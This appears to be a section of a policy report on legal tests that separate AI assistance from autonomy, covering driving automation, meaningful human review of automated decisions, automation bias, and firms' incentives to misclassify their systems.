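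Using "self-driving" in the name of Tesla's driver-assistance system affected its prospects of approval in Europe. Dutch regulators approved a more restrictive version of the system in April 2026 and said that a car equipped with it "is not self-driving". By October, Tesla was calling the system "Tesla Assisted Driving" on its European websites but keeping the old name in the United States, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Drops 'Self-Driving' Branding to Appease Europe Regulators* (2026). Germany had gotten Tesla to make the change and promised to support rapid approval across Europe, according to 24matins' *Tesla : un changement de nom pour accélérer l'arrivée de la conduite assistée* (2026).

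None of these disputes changed the software's classification from driver assistance to self-driving. They made the label fit the class Tesla had chosen. The more accurate name is useful if it stops drivers from overestimating the system, but it does not show whether they can supervise it safely.

### The UK asks an authority to decide

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government decides whether a vehicle counts as self-driving, instead of the maker. The transport secretary can authorise a vehicle only if it passes a "self-driving test", which requires that the maker intends a feature to let the vehicle travel autonomously and that the vehicle can do so safely and legally.

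Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. This puts the line between driver assistance and self-driving in roughly the same place as the SAE levels, but the Act adds a test of capability. It also requires the government's safety principles to aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

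Authorisation also moves legal responsibility. While the feature is driving, the person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge", who generally cannot be guilty of offences that arise from how the car drives. A company called the authorised self-driving entity answers to the regulator for the car's behaviour. The user remains responsible for matters such as insurance, and must resume driving once the car has issued a valid request and enough time has passed. A 2018 law requires the insurer to compensate victims of crashes that an automated vehicle causes while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

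The Act also lets the government reserve certain terms for authorised vehicles, and makes it an offence to market other vehicles in a way likely to confuse drivers about whether they need to pay attention. A British regulator would therefore not need to begin, as California did, by arguing under general advertising rules about what a brand name implies.

But the intention part of the test leaves a gap. A maker that always tells owners to supervise does not need authorisation, even if its car very rarely makes a mistake, and the owner remains the driver in law. The Act therefore does little about makers that understate their cars' autonomy, although it can stop them from overstating it. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, so there is no record yet of how officials apply the test.

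### Crash reports for two classes of car

Since 2021, an NHTSA order has required companies to report certain crashes if an automated or Level 2 system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. A crash can therefore be reportable even if the system handed control back to the driver just before impact. NHTSA amended the order in June 2025.

| Type of crash | Level 2 system | Level 3 to 5 system |
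|---|---|---|
| Involves a death, hospital treatment, an airbag, or a pedestrian or cyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Minor collision with property damage above $1,000 | No report | Monthly report |

The most serious crashes previously required a first report within one day and an update within ten, according to NHTSA. The amendment also added the damage threshold for minor crashes involving automated systems (NHTSA).

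The different reporting duties make the two sets of figures hard to compare. If a robotaxi dents a parked car, the crash may enter the federal data, but it wouldn't if a supervised car did the same damage. Companies also learn of crashes in different ways. A robotaxi operator can inspect its own fleet, while the maker of a privately owned car may depend on the car to transmit data or the owner to complain.

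Companies have also misclassified their systems, with NHTSA finding that some had reported Level 2 systems as automated ones and others had done the reverse. This is fairly direct evidence that self-classification produces errors even when the definitions are detailed, although the agency doesn't say how many. It has been working with companies to correct them.

NHTSA can investigate a system and seek a recall at any level of automation, whatever the system is called, which limits the harm a misleading label can do. In a letter to Tesla, NHTSA (2021) pointed out that the company's software was in use on public roads even though Tesla called it "beta".

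### How well people supervise

Level 2 is safe only if drivers watch the road. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, Reagan and colleagues (2021) studied volunteers who drove unfamiliar cars for a month. Ten of them had a Volvo that could steer and control its speed. By the end of the month, they were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement while using this system, such as taking both hands off the wheel or using a phone. Ten drivers are too few to give a precise rate, but the increase is worrying because it suggests that drivers supervise the system less well with practice.

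Better software can add to the problem. Companies such as Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, have long argued that a person will stop paying attention to a car that drives perfectly for 1,000 miles before making a serious mistake, as Ars Technica explains. Suppose someone drives 12,000 miles a year:

| Average distance between serious mistakes | How often the driver must catch one |
|---|---|
| 1,000 miles | Once a month |
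| 100,000 miles | About once in eight years |
| 1 million miles | About once in 83 years |

If the car needs human intervention once every 100,000 miles, it still falls well short of the standard Tesla described to California, but a driver could go years without having to intervene. It seems unrealistic to expect that driver to be ready to take over at the moment it's necessary.

In an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot that it closed in April 2024, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes and found 467 that were relevant. In 211 of these, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data to tell, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds, long enough for a car at 60 mph to travel 440 feet.

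NHTSA linked at least 13 fatal crashes to foreseeable misuse of Tesla's Autopilot. Tesla had recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to strengthen their warnings to drivers. These figures show that many drivers were not supervising the car, which a Level 2 system requires them to do. Because the figures leave out crashes that drivers or the software prevented, they can't establish whether Autopilot was more dangerous than ordinary driving.

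People have less to do at Level 3, but they must still respond in time. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang et al., 2019) combined 129 experiments and found that people took about 2.7 seconds on average to take over, and longer when they held a phone or tablet, so allowing ten seconds seems generous.

The slowest drivers matter more than the average, though. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over when there was no emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At 70 mph, the slowest would have travelled half a mile in that time. They might have reacted faster to a real danger, but after taking the wheel, a driver who has been reading still has to work out what is happening on the road.

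### Supervisors who are not in the driving seat

The legal line in driving is still firmer than most of the others because it concerns one task, and a car can record whether the driver or the system was steering, when the system requested help and how quickly the driver responded. After a crash, an investigator can compare this record with the maker's description of the system. No comparable record shows whether a doctor thought about an AI's diagnosis before accepting it. Where an authority must also approve the driving system, as in the UK and the Netherlands, someone other than the maker checks the maker's description before the public relies on it.

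The line is less clear when the person supervising the car is somewhere else. SAE International's standard for driving automation distinguishes remote driving, in which a distant person steers or brakes in real time, from remote assistance, in which that person only sends advice to the car. In SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), the chair of the committee behind the standard called these definitions one of the more important changes in the 2021 revision.

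In one of the standard's examples, a Level 4 car stops because an object in its lane looks too large to drive over. A remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and instructs the car to proceed. The car stays at Level 4 because it performs the whole driving task. But it waits for the assistant's answer, and a wrong answer could hurt someone. The definition doesn't limit how often a car may ask for help, so a car that needed help every mile could be in the same class as one that needed it once a month.

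The table applies both definitions to different supervisors. The UK answers are a reading of the Act's wording, which no court has applied to these facts.

| Arrangement | SAE level | Is the car travelling autonomously under the UK Act? |
|---|---|---|
| An owner supervises a driver-assistance feature | 2 | No |
| An employee watches the road in a car designed to drive without one | 4 | No, if the employee is ready to intervene immediately |
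| A remote person does not watch but takes over when the car asks | 3 | Probably |
| A remote person answers the car's occasional questions | 4 | Probably |
| A remote person steers the car throughout | 0 | No |

The employee in the second row shows how far the definitions can differ. Under the SAE standard, the car already counts as Level 4 if its maker plans to remove the employee eventually. The UK definition depends on what the employee does during the journey. This fits the safety question better, because a trip with a good monitor gives little evidence of how the car would manage alone. Robotaxi companies usually withdraw such monitors gradually, much as Utah withdraws physicians from its prescribing pilots.

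Where an employee sits can also mislead the public. A car looks more independent with a monitor in the passenger seat than with one behind the wheel, but both monitors may be watching for the same mistakes. The one in the passenger seat may be less able to correct them, because they may only have a button to stop the car. To classify the trip, an official would need to know what the monitor can do and how often they intervene, which people on the street can't see.

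## Decisions with and without meaningful human involvement

Whether a safety monitor is supervising a car depends on what they can do and whether they are watching. The same facts matter when a bank, an employer or a public office uses software to make decisions about people. Several laws give people extra rights if no human took a real part in such a decision. An employee who merely passes on the software's answer presumably shouldn't count as taking part, but legislatures define meaningful involvement in quite different ways.

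### Five formulas and one refused loan

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. In guidance from 2018, European data protection authorities said that human involvement takes a decision outside the article only if it is more than a token gesture and comes from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. This rules out a literal reading of "solely", which would let a firm avoid the article by having someone press a button.

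The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics.

The UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the new test in *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026). An article published by the legal directory Chambers explains that a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect and have the authority to change it. A manager who reviews a sample of refusals a week later would therefore not count. Baum and Laux treat such delayed review as a real form of control, but only over future decisions, so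 it does not help people who have already been refused.

California's privacy agency adopted rules in 2025 for technology that replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. The rules define "substantially" with a yes-or-no test, though the word suggests a matter of degree. Technology meets the test if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, must analyse it along with other relevant information, and must have the authority to change the decision.

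Colorado's 2024 AI act covered systems whose output was a "substantial factor" in an important decision, meaning it assisted the decision and could alter the outcome. The state delayed the act's start from February to 30 June 2026. After a federal lawsuit, the attorney general said he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

Colorado's governor signed a replacement for the Colorado AI Act on 14 May 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies if an automated output "materially influences" a decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company x.AI delays the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

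Suppose someone applies to a bank for a loan. A credit agency's software gives the applicant a low score, the bank's system recommends refusal, and a loan officer clicks "refuse". In one version, the officer has three minutes for each file and never opens the applicant's payslips. In the other, the officer reads the payslips and bank statements, is free to approve the loan, and refuses because the applicant's job ends next month.

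| Law | Officer never opens the file | Officer weighs the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| EU, "solely automated" | Covered | Probably not covered |
| UK, no "meaningful human involvement" | Covered | Not covered |
| California, "replace or substantially replace" | Meets the test, but an exemption probably applies | Not covered |
| Colorado's 2024 act, "substantial factor" | Covered | Covered |
| Colorado's 2026 act, "materially influence" | Covered | Probably covered |

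California's privacy statute exempts personal information that a federal financial privacy law already covers, regardless of the officer's role. The exempt information includes most of what a bank collects for a consumer loan, so the rules may do little for an ordinary borrower even though they list lending as a significant decision.

Only Colorado's law covers both versions of the refusal. In the EU and the UK, the special rules don't apply to the bank's decision if the officer reviews it carefully, so the applicant's rights depend on the quality of a review the applicant cannot see.

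In the EU, a bank may make a solely automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the applicant's explicit consent. The law firm Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* describes this as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains. Emma Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the UK as moving from a ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards. The safeguards include a right to human intervention, and stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. The UK change took effect on 5 February 2026 and does not apply to earlier decisions.

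In Colorado, the bank would have to explain the software's role within 30 days of the refusal. The applicant could correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review", though only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Colorado thus uses human involvement mainly as a remedy. In the other three places, whether the special rules apply also depends on human involvement.

### When the score is itself the decision

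A loan officer may take the last step in a loan application after another company has produced the applicant's credit score. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered whether the company that produced the score had already made the decision. Lawyers usually call the case SCHUFA, after the German credit agency involved.

A lender refused a loan to a person known as OQ after receiving information from SCHUFA. OQ asked the agency to disclose the data it held and delete anything incorrect. SCHUFA disclosed the score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

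The CJEU ruled that producing a score is an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract with the person. The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the lender were treated as making a decision, the agency would not owe OQ an explanation under the rules on automated decisions. The lender might owe one but would generally not know how the agency calculated the score.

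A final human signature is therefore no longer a complete defence, because the automated decision may be complete before anyone signs. If a bank's loan officers have full authority to approve loans but refuse nearly everyone with a low score, the agency that produced the score may still have to comply with Article 22. The signature helps only if the person signing gives real weight to something other than the score.

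How much weight is enough remains unclear. An analysis on the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU relied on the German court's description of lenders' behavior, in which an insufficient score led to a refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU did not have to say what would happen if lenders ignored the score a fifth or a third of the time.

The test also makes the agency's duties depend on how its customers use the score. Suppose two banks buy the same score. One refuses 98 of every 100 applicants below a certain value, while the other refuses 55. The score looks like a decision at the first bank, but perhaps only like evidence at the second. The agency would need both banks' records to know this. Even 98 refusals don't prove that the first bank relies on the score, since careful officers might reach the same answers from the applicants' payslips.

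The ruling could matter well beyond credit. In the insurance example, a clerk who approves 199 of 200 drafts arguably draws strongly on them, so a claimant could argue that the software had already decided the claim. If an outside supplier runs the software, the supplier might have duties to the claimant too. The CJEU ruled on a probability value, not a written draft, but its reasoning seems to fit both. UK courts don't have to follow a 2023 EU judgment, but the law firm Wiggin reports that the ICO proposes a broad meaning for "decision", which might also include some scores.

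### The AI Act's exemption for minor tasks

The EU's AI Act classifies systems differently. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, such as employment, education and essential services, and a system intended for one of these uses is normally "high-risk". The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, state that human involvement "has no effect" on whether a system's purpose is on the list. Once a system is classed as high-risk, its maker and user must provide human oversight.

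Evaluating a person's creditworthiness is on the list, so both loan officers in the example use a high-risk system. But Article 6(3) lets a maker exempt a listed system that meets at least one of four conditions. The examples below come from the draft guidelines.

| The system is intended to | Task that may qualify | Task that does not |
|---|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Sorting visa documents into fixed folders | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
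| Improve the result of completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished decision | Proposing a substantially different result |
| Detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Comparing officials' completed eligibility checks with earlier ones | Proposing a new assessment based on the earlier ones |
| Prepare for an assessment | Finding the legal provisions an official may need | Recommending how to decide the case |

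These conditions separate small contributions to a decision from large ones. Many assistive systems are high-risk under them because a specific recommendation counts as a large contribution, even when a person is free to reject it.

A system that profiles people cannot qualify for the exemption under any of the four conditions. A credit score predicts how someone will behave, so its maker cannot use the exemption. The profiling rule can also exclude tools that seem minor. The European Commission gives the example of software that checks recruiters' decisions for departures from company policy. The software might otherwise qualify as pattern detection, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

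Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, reads the draft guidelines to mean that a system is not exempt if a person is present but "cannot in fact overturn the output". The guidelines' chapter on Annex III is stricter. A maker can't obtain the exemption "simply by adding" a requirement for human involvement, even if the person can overturn every output. The person's role matters only as evidence that the system's own task is procedural, preparatory or otherwise minor.

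A reviewer's power to change the result does matter under the condition on past decisions. That condition allows a system to lead officials to replace a completed assessment only after "proper" human review, which the draft describes as meaningful and comprehensive, and a reviewer without that power could hardly provide it.

The guidelines also make it difficult to keep an exemption by dividing a decision among several components. If the components together materially influence the decision, the maker must assess them as one system, including when they are AI agents that coordinate with each other. A program that only sorts loan documents could lose its exemption if it feeds a larger system that scores the applicant.

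The AI Act relies on a list of purposes, so some results have little to do with autonomy. The entry on insurance covers risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. The draft leaves out home insurance and, even for health insurance, claims management. The household claims system in the insurance example would therefore fall outside this entry even if it refused claims without a clerk's involvement. Colorado's new act, by contrast, expressly includes claims decisions. The draft also treats travel loans as non-essential, so a scoring system would be covered if sold for mortgages but not if sold only for travel loans.

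Makers decide for themselves whether their system qualifies for the exemption. They must document their reasoning and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can reclassify it and impose penalties. The law firm Steptoe notes that a 2026 amendment kept registration mandatory but reduced the information required. Makers no longer have to enter a short summary of why they consider the system exempt, which makes it harder for outsiders to challenge that decision.

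The same amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. The guidelines were still a draft after the postponement, according to the law firm Gowling WLG. No authority has yet had to enforce the human-oversight duty for these systems.

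### People who follow wrong advice

All these rules rest on the hope that a competent person who is free to disagree will catch at least some of the software's mistakes. Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in medicine, by deliberately giving clinicians wrong advice.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were wrong for 12 of the mammograms. The least experienced radiologists assessed about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, and about 20% when it was wrong. Experience helped a good deal, but even the most experienced radiologists assessed only 46% correctly when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 82% when it was right.

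*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) reports a larger experiment that tested whether explanations solve the problem. In it, 457 US clinicians read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy without AI was 73%. A reasonably good model raised it by 2.9 percentage points, and a deliberately biased one lowered it by 11.3. When the biased model also showed which parts of the X-ray had influenced it, accuracy was still 9.1 points lower than without AI. The difference between the biased model's results with and without explanations was small enough to be due to chance.

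*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a similar trial with a language model. The 44 physicians, all in Pakistan, had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had six cases to diagnose and could consult ChatGPT's advice. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73%, compared with 85% for the others, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors did not affect scores on the three unaltered cases, they lowered scores on the altered ones by about 28 points.

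Bauer cites a trial in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. This is a share of the errors, not of all decisions, so it doesn't show whether AI made the clinicians less accurate overall. If AI reduced the errors from 100 to 44, and 20 of the remaining 44 came from trusting it too much, the share would be about 45%, but patients would still be much better off.

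The experiments can't give a failure rate for a real loan department. Researchers included many more mistakes than a good commercial system would make, and people may become less watchful when mistakes are rare. On the other hand, participants may have taken less care because their mistakes could not harm a patient. The experiments do establish that authority and professional competence are not enough for meaningful involvement, because every participant was free to reject the advice.

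At least one study of actual work is more encouraging. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff used a risk score to help decide which calls to investigate. A technical fault caused the system to show wrong scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

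The hotline staff had evidence of their own, including what the caller had told them. Baum and Laux distinguish between people who form a judgement separately from a machine and people who form it through the machine. The careful loan officer belongs in the first group if they read the payslips before seeing the score. An officer who sees only the score and the computer's summary has little basis for disagreeing. None of the five formulas requires the officer to look at the evidence first, although this would be a fairly easy precaution.

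### What an override rate can show

Regulators rarely have experiments on the firm they are examining. The obvious substitute is the override rate, the share of the software's recommendations that people reject.

Poland's job centres once used a computer questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than one in 100 cases, according to the digital rights group Panoptykon. Reported reasons included lack of time, fear of supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. These reasons suggest that clerks weren't properly reviewing the profiles, but clerks who checked every file and found few mistakes could produce the same low rate.

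Suppose two banks each process 1,000 recommendations, and their officers never reject a correct one.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 10 | 100 |
| Share of them that officers catch | 90% | 9% |
| Overrides | 9 | 9 |
| Override rate | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Wrong decisions that reach applicants | 1 | 91 |

A regulator who saw only the override rate could not distinguish Bank A, which has a good model and attentive officers, from Bank B, which has a poor model and officers who miss almost all of its errors. A rule that required at least 5% overrides would force Bank A's officers to reject correct recommendations.

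A high override rate can also be misleading evidence of meaningful human involvement. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed studies in which clinicians dismissed between 49% and 96% of the warnings that appeared when they prescribed medicines. Many of those warnings were irrelevant to the patient, and clinicians who see too many irrelevant warnings may start dismissing important ones too. They may therefore be overriding the computer without checking whether its warnings are right.

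To tell the two banks apart, a regulator needs to know how many recommendations were wrong. One way is to plant known errors. If each bank added 50 files with wrong recommendations, Bank A's officers would catch about 45 and Bank B's four or five, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The banks would have to remove the planted files before they affected anyone. The test might also overstate the share of errors Bank A's officers usually catch, because it would make errors nearly six times as common as usual, and officers who keep finding mistakes probably look harder for them.

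A less artificial method is to have a second officer decide a random sample of files without seeing the recommendation. In a sample of 300, Bank A's model would be wrong about three times and Bank B's about 30. Two careful officers will sometimes disagree about the same loan, as the doctors who reviewed Utah's prescription renewals did, so the bank would also need to measure how often its officers disagree.

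The time spent on each case is easier to collect than an override rate, and is sometimes enough to show whether human review was meaningful. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete, but if the figure is right, the doctors were not reading patients' files.

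### What an auditor can and cannot check

The argument for legal tests of involvement is that an auditor can check many of the conditions that make involvement possible. Colorado's new act has the most detailed list of requirements. The reviewer must be trained for the review and have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. They must consider the available, relevant primary evidence and "not default to the system output". They also need enough information to understand the output's purpose, limitations and the main factors behind it.

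An auditor can test a reviewer's authority by checking what the software lets them do and whether an override requires extra forms or a supervisor's permission. The auditor can also check staff records for training and computer logs for whether anyone opened the payslips, and can calculate whether the workload leaves enough time for review. If reading a household insurance claim properly takes five minutes, a clerk who has two minutes and 24 seconds per claim cannot read them all properly.

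These checks work best for ruling out meaningful involvement. An officer without authority, time or access to the file cannot be meaningfully involved, and a firm that knows an auditor will check for these has a reason to provide them. This is especially useful because the ICO (2026) cites evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to the law firm Edwin Coe, the ICO was expected to finish its guidance later in 2026 and must also prepare a statutory code of practice.

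The opposing argument is that a firm can pass all of these checks while its staff still follow the software. Bauer calls procedure "a poor proxy" for the ability to override, and argues that this ability declines when the system is good, because reviewers get little practice at finding mistakes. The trial in Pakistan supports the first point. Those physicians had training, authority and access to other sources, so an auditor reviewing the paperwork would probably have passed them.

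Ben Green goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which surveys 41 such policies. He argues that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, and that requiring oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable. It can also shift blame to the employee who signed off on the decision. For example, a clerk with two minutes per claim can easily be blamed for an error that the insurer's software and staffing made likely.

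The objection is a persuasive reason not to treat a passed audit as proof, but reviewers' authority and time are still worth checking. A firm that wants credit for human involvement could reasonably be required to also show how many planted errors its reviewers catch. Of Colorado's requirements, the ban on defaulting to the system's output most needs such a test, because training certificates and access logs cannot show that reviewers comply with it.

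Wrongly accepting human involvement as meaningful also does more harm under some laws than others. In Colorado, the applicant would get a poor review from the bank but keep the right to an explanation and to correct the data. In the UK, the bank's decision would no longer count as solely automated, so the applicant would lose the special right to contest it even though the bank's officer never opened the file.

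## How firms get onto the favoured side

A UK bank has a reason to pass off a token review as a meaningful one. Every classification line tempts firms to some degree to claim the better class falsely, and the temptation is stronger when that class is worth more and a false claim is less likely to fail.

### When reclassifying pays

A firm gains by changing its class when:

**B > C + pF**

B is the benefit of the better class and C is the cost of the change. p is the probability that officials detect a false claim, and F is what the firm loses if they do, including any benefit it has to repay.

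Suppose a legislature offers a 10% tax credit for augmenting AI if a person meaningfully reviews each decision. A large insurer spends $2 million on software that settles claims by itself, which would earn a $200,000 credit if it qualified. To make it appear to qualify, the insurer pays a clerk $50,000 to approve claims in batches without reading them. If officials have a 10% chance of finding out, and would take back the credit and add a fine of 20% of its value, the expected penalty is 10% of $240,000, or $24,000. The sham therefore has an expected cost of $74,000 and brings in $200,000. Officials would have to detect more than 62.5% of such cases to make it unprofitable.

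The insurer could also redesign the work so that clerks read each file and form a view before they see the software's draft. If this costs $150,000, it leaves only $50,000 of the credit, but the insurer would not risk a penalty in an audit. It would prefer the redesign to the sham once the chance of detection exceeds about 42%. Making honest compliance cheaper therefore reduces gaming, even if officials catch no more cheats. The inequality does not account for honesty, and many firms obey laws they could profitably break.

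### A cliff or a slope

Tax economists use the word "notch" for a threshold at which a firm's whole treatment changes. Suppose the credit depends on the share of claims-handling hours that people still work. Under a notch, a firm gets the full 10% if the share is at least 50%, and nothing otherwise. Under a gradual scale, it gets 0.1% for each percentage point. The table shows how much a firm with the same $2 million system would gain by overstating the share by two points.

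| True share | Notch at 50% | Gradual scale |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Nothing | $4,000 |
| 49% | $200,000 | $4,000 |
| 60% | Nothing | $4,000 |

If adjusting the timesheets costs $5,000, only the firm at 49% would bother. Its lie would also be hard to prove, because two points could easily be an honest mistake. But the gradual scale gives every firm some reason to exaggerate, since an overstatement of 20 points would be worth $40,000 to any of the three. With a notch, officials can at least focus their checks on firms that report figures near the threshold.

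### Five ways across the line

| Method | What the insurer does | Test it defeats |
|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | Calls the system "decision support" in its manual and contracts | Declared purpose, or an activity that the firm records in its own accounts |
| Nominal reviewer | Has a clerk approve 200 claims at once | A rule that a person must approve each decision |
| Splitting | Buys the coverage check, the fraud check and the payment program as separate products | An exemption for systems that perform a minor task |
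| Bundling | Buys software that replaces clerks together with a tool that helps them, and claims the credit on both | A test of the whole purchase by its main purpose |
| Not reporting | Decides that the law doesn't apply and files nothing | Any duty that begins with the firm's own classification |

Relabelling can run in both directions at once, as when Tesla described its software to officials as driver assistance and to customers as self-driving.

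A law that assesses every component separately prevents bundling but encourages splitting, and a law that assesses the whole system does the reverse. A rule like the US research credit's gives a firm some choice of what is assessed, because the firm can narrow its claim to a part that qualifies. A legislature could reduce the problem by defining the unit to be assessed, for instance as everything that contributes to one decision about one claimant.

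None of the five methods changes what the system does to claimants or clerks. The insurer's redesign does, and a law that favours human review is presumably meant to encourage that kind of response. But a real change to a product isn't always useful. When the FDA objected to medical software that gave a single recommendation, a developer could have added two inferior treatments to the one correct answer, which would not have helped any patient.

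### What Chinese tax returns revealed

The best measurement of relabelling concerns research spending. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used tax records covering about 300,000 manufacturers a year to study a programme called InnoCom. InnoCom cuts a firm's profit tax to 15% if its research spending reaches a set share of sales and it meets some other conditions. A 2008 reform lowered the standard rate for Chinese-owned firms from 33% to 25% and replaced the single research threshold of 5% with three.

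| Annual sales | Threshold after 2008 | Estimated rise in reported research, 2011 | Drop in other administrative costs at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 million yuan | 6% | 10% | 1.4% of sales |
| 50 to 200 million yuan | 4% | 17% | 1.3% of sales |
| Above 200 million yuan | 3% | 25% | 0.8% of sales |

The estimated rises are averages for firms close enough to a threshold to respond to it.

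The jump in tax treatment is large. A firm with sales of 300 million yuan, a taxable profit of 30 million and research spending of 7.5 million spends 2.5% of its sales on research. Another 1.5 million yuan of research would take it to 3% and cut its tax bill by about 3 million. The firm could profit by doing that research, and could profit even more by moving 1.5 million yuan of office costs into the research account instead.

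Firms clustered just above the threshold for their own size, but not at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned firms provide further evidence that the tax benefit was the cause. Before 2008 they already paid low tax rates, so they had little use for the programme and did not cluster. After the reform removed their advantage, they also clustered at 3%.

Clustering alone could mean that firms were doing more research. To look for relabelling, Chen and colleagues used the fact that Chinese accounts record research under administrative expenses, alongside items such as office salaries and travel. A firm that does more research has no particular reason to cut its travel budget at the same time, yet other administrative costs fell abruptly at each threshold. Among large firms, the drop equalled 26% of the research spending they needed to qualify. They found no sign that firms manipulated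 their sales figures, perhaps because the tax authority could check sales against customers' invoices.

Chen and colleagues fitted a model to these patterns and estimate that 24.2% of reported research spending was relabelled. In an earlier version of the paper, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018) estimated that relabelling made up 30% of the increase in reported research. The two estimates don't conflict because they are shares of different totals. On either measure, most of the research was real. The estimated relabelled share may be a little too high, since some firms could have moved money from administration to research or begun to record research they had overlooked.

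Depending on the year, between 50% and 64% of the large firms that could have reached the threshold stayed below it. To qualify, firms also had to employ enough graduates, sell enough "high-tech" products and undergo a special audit, all of which added to the cost of qualifying.

The special audit matters for the choice between a notch and a gradual scale. In the study's simulations, an ordinary credit that rises with spending works better where firms have little reason to relabel. Where relabelling is common, a notch can work better, because inspectors can concentrate on the fewer firms that apply. This seriously qualifies the usual case against notches, but only if those inspections take place. The simulations also suggest that a bigger tax cut or a lower threshold attracts firms with stronger motives to relabel.

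The 24.2% figure is a poor guide to how many firms would relabel their AI, but a tax office could borrow the method. The office would need a second set of figures from which the relabelled item disappears. For example, if insurers near a threshold suddenly reported more hours of "claims review" and an equal drop in other clerical hours, the office would have reason to visit them.

### New York City's hiring law

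New York City's Local Law 144 lets an employer reach the favoured side without changing anything, and sometimes without telling anyone. The city passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. It covers tools that use AI, machine learning, data analytics or statistical modelling to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring and promotion. An employer must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

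The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's rate is 0.8 times the men's, and a federal rule of thumb treats any lower ratio as a warning sign. The law does not require an employer to act on a bad result (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *Automated Employment Decision Tools*, 2023), but discrimination is still illegal.

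Because the statute covers tools that assist as well as tools that replace, an employer can't escape merely by having a manager make the final choice. The way out is the word "substantially". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules limit it to three situations:

- the employer relies only on the tool's output
- the employer gives the output more weight than any other criterion
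- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including human judgement

One commenter in the public record of the rulemaking, NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), asked the city to narrow the definition further by removing data analytics and statistical modelling. The city kept both terms, but Gerchick and colleagues cite earlier research which found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition.

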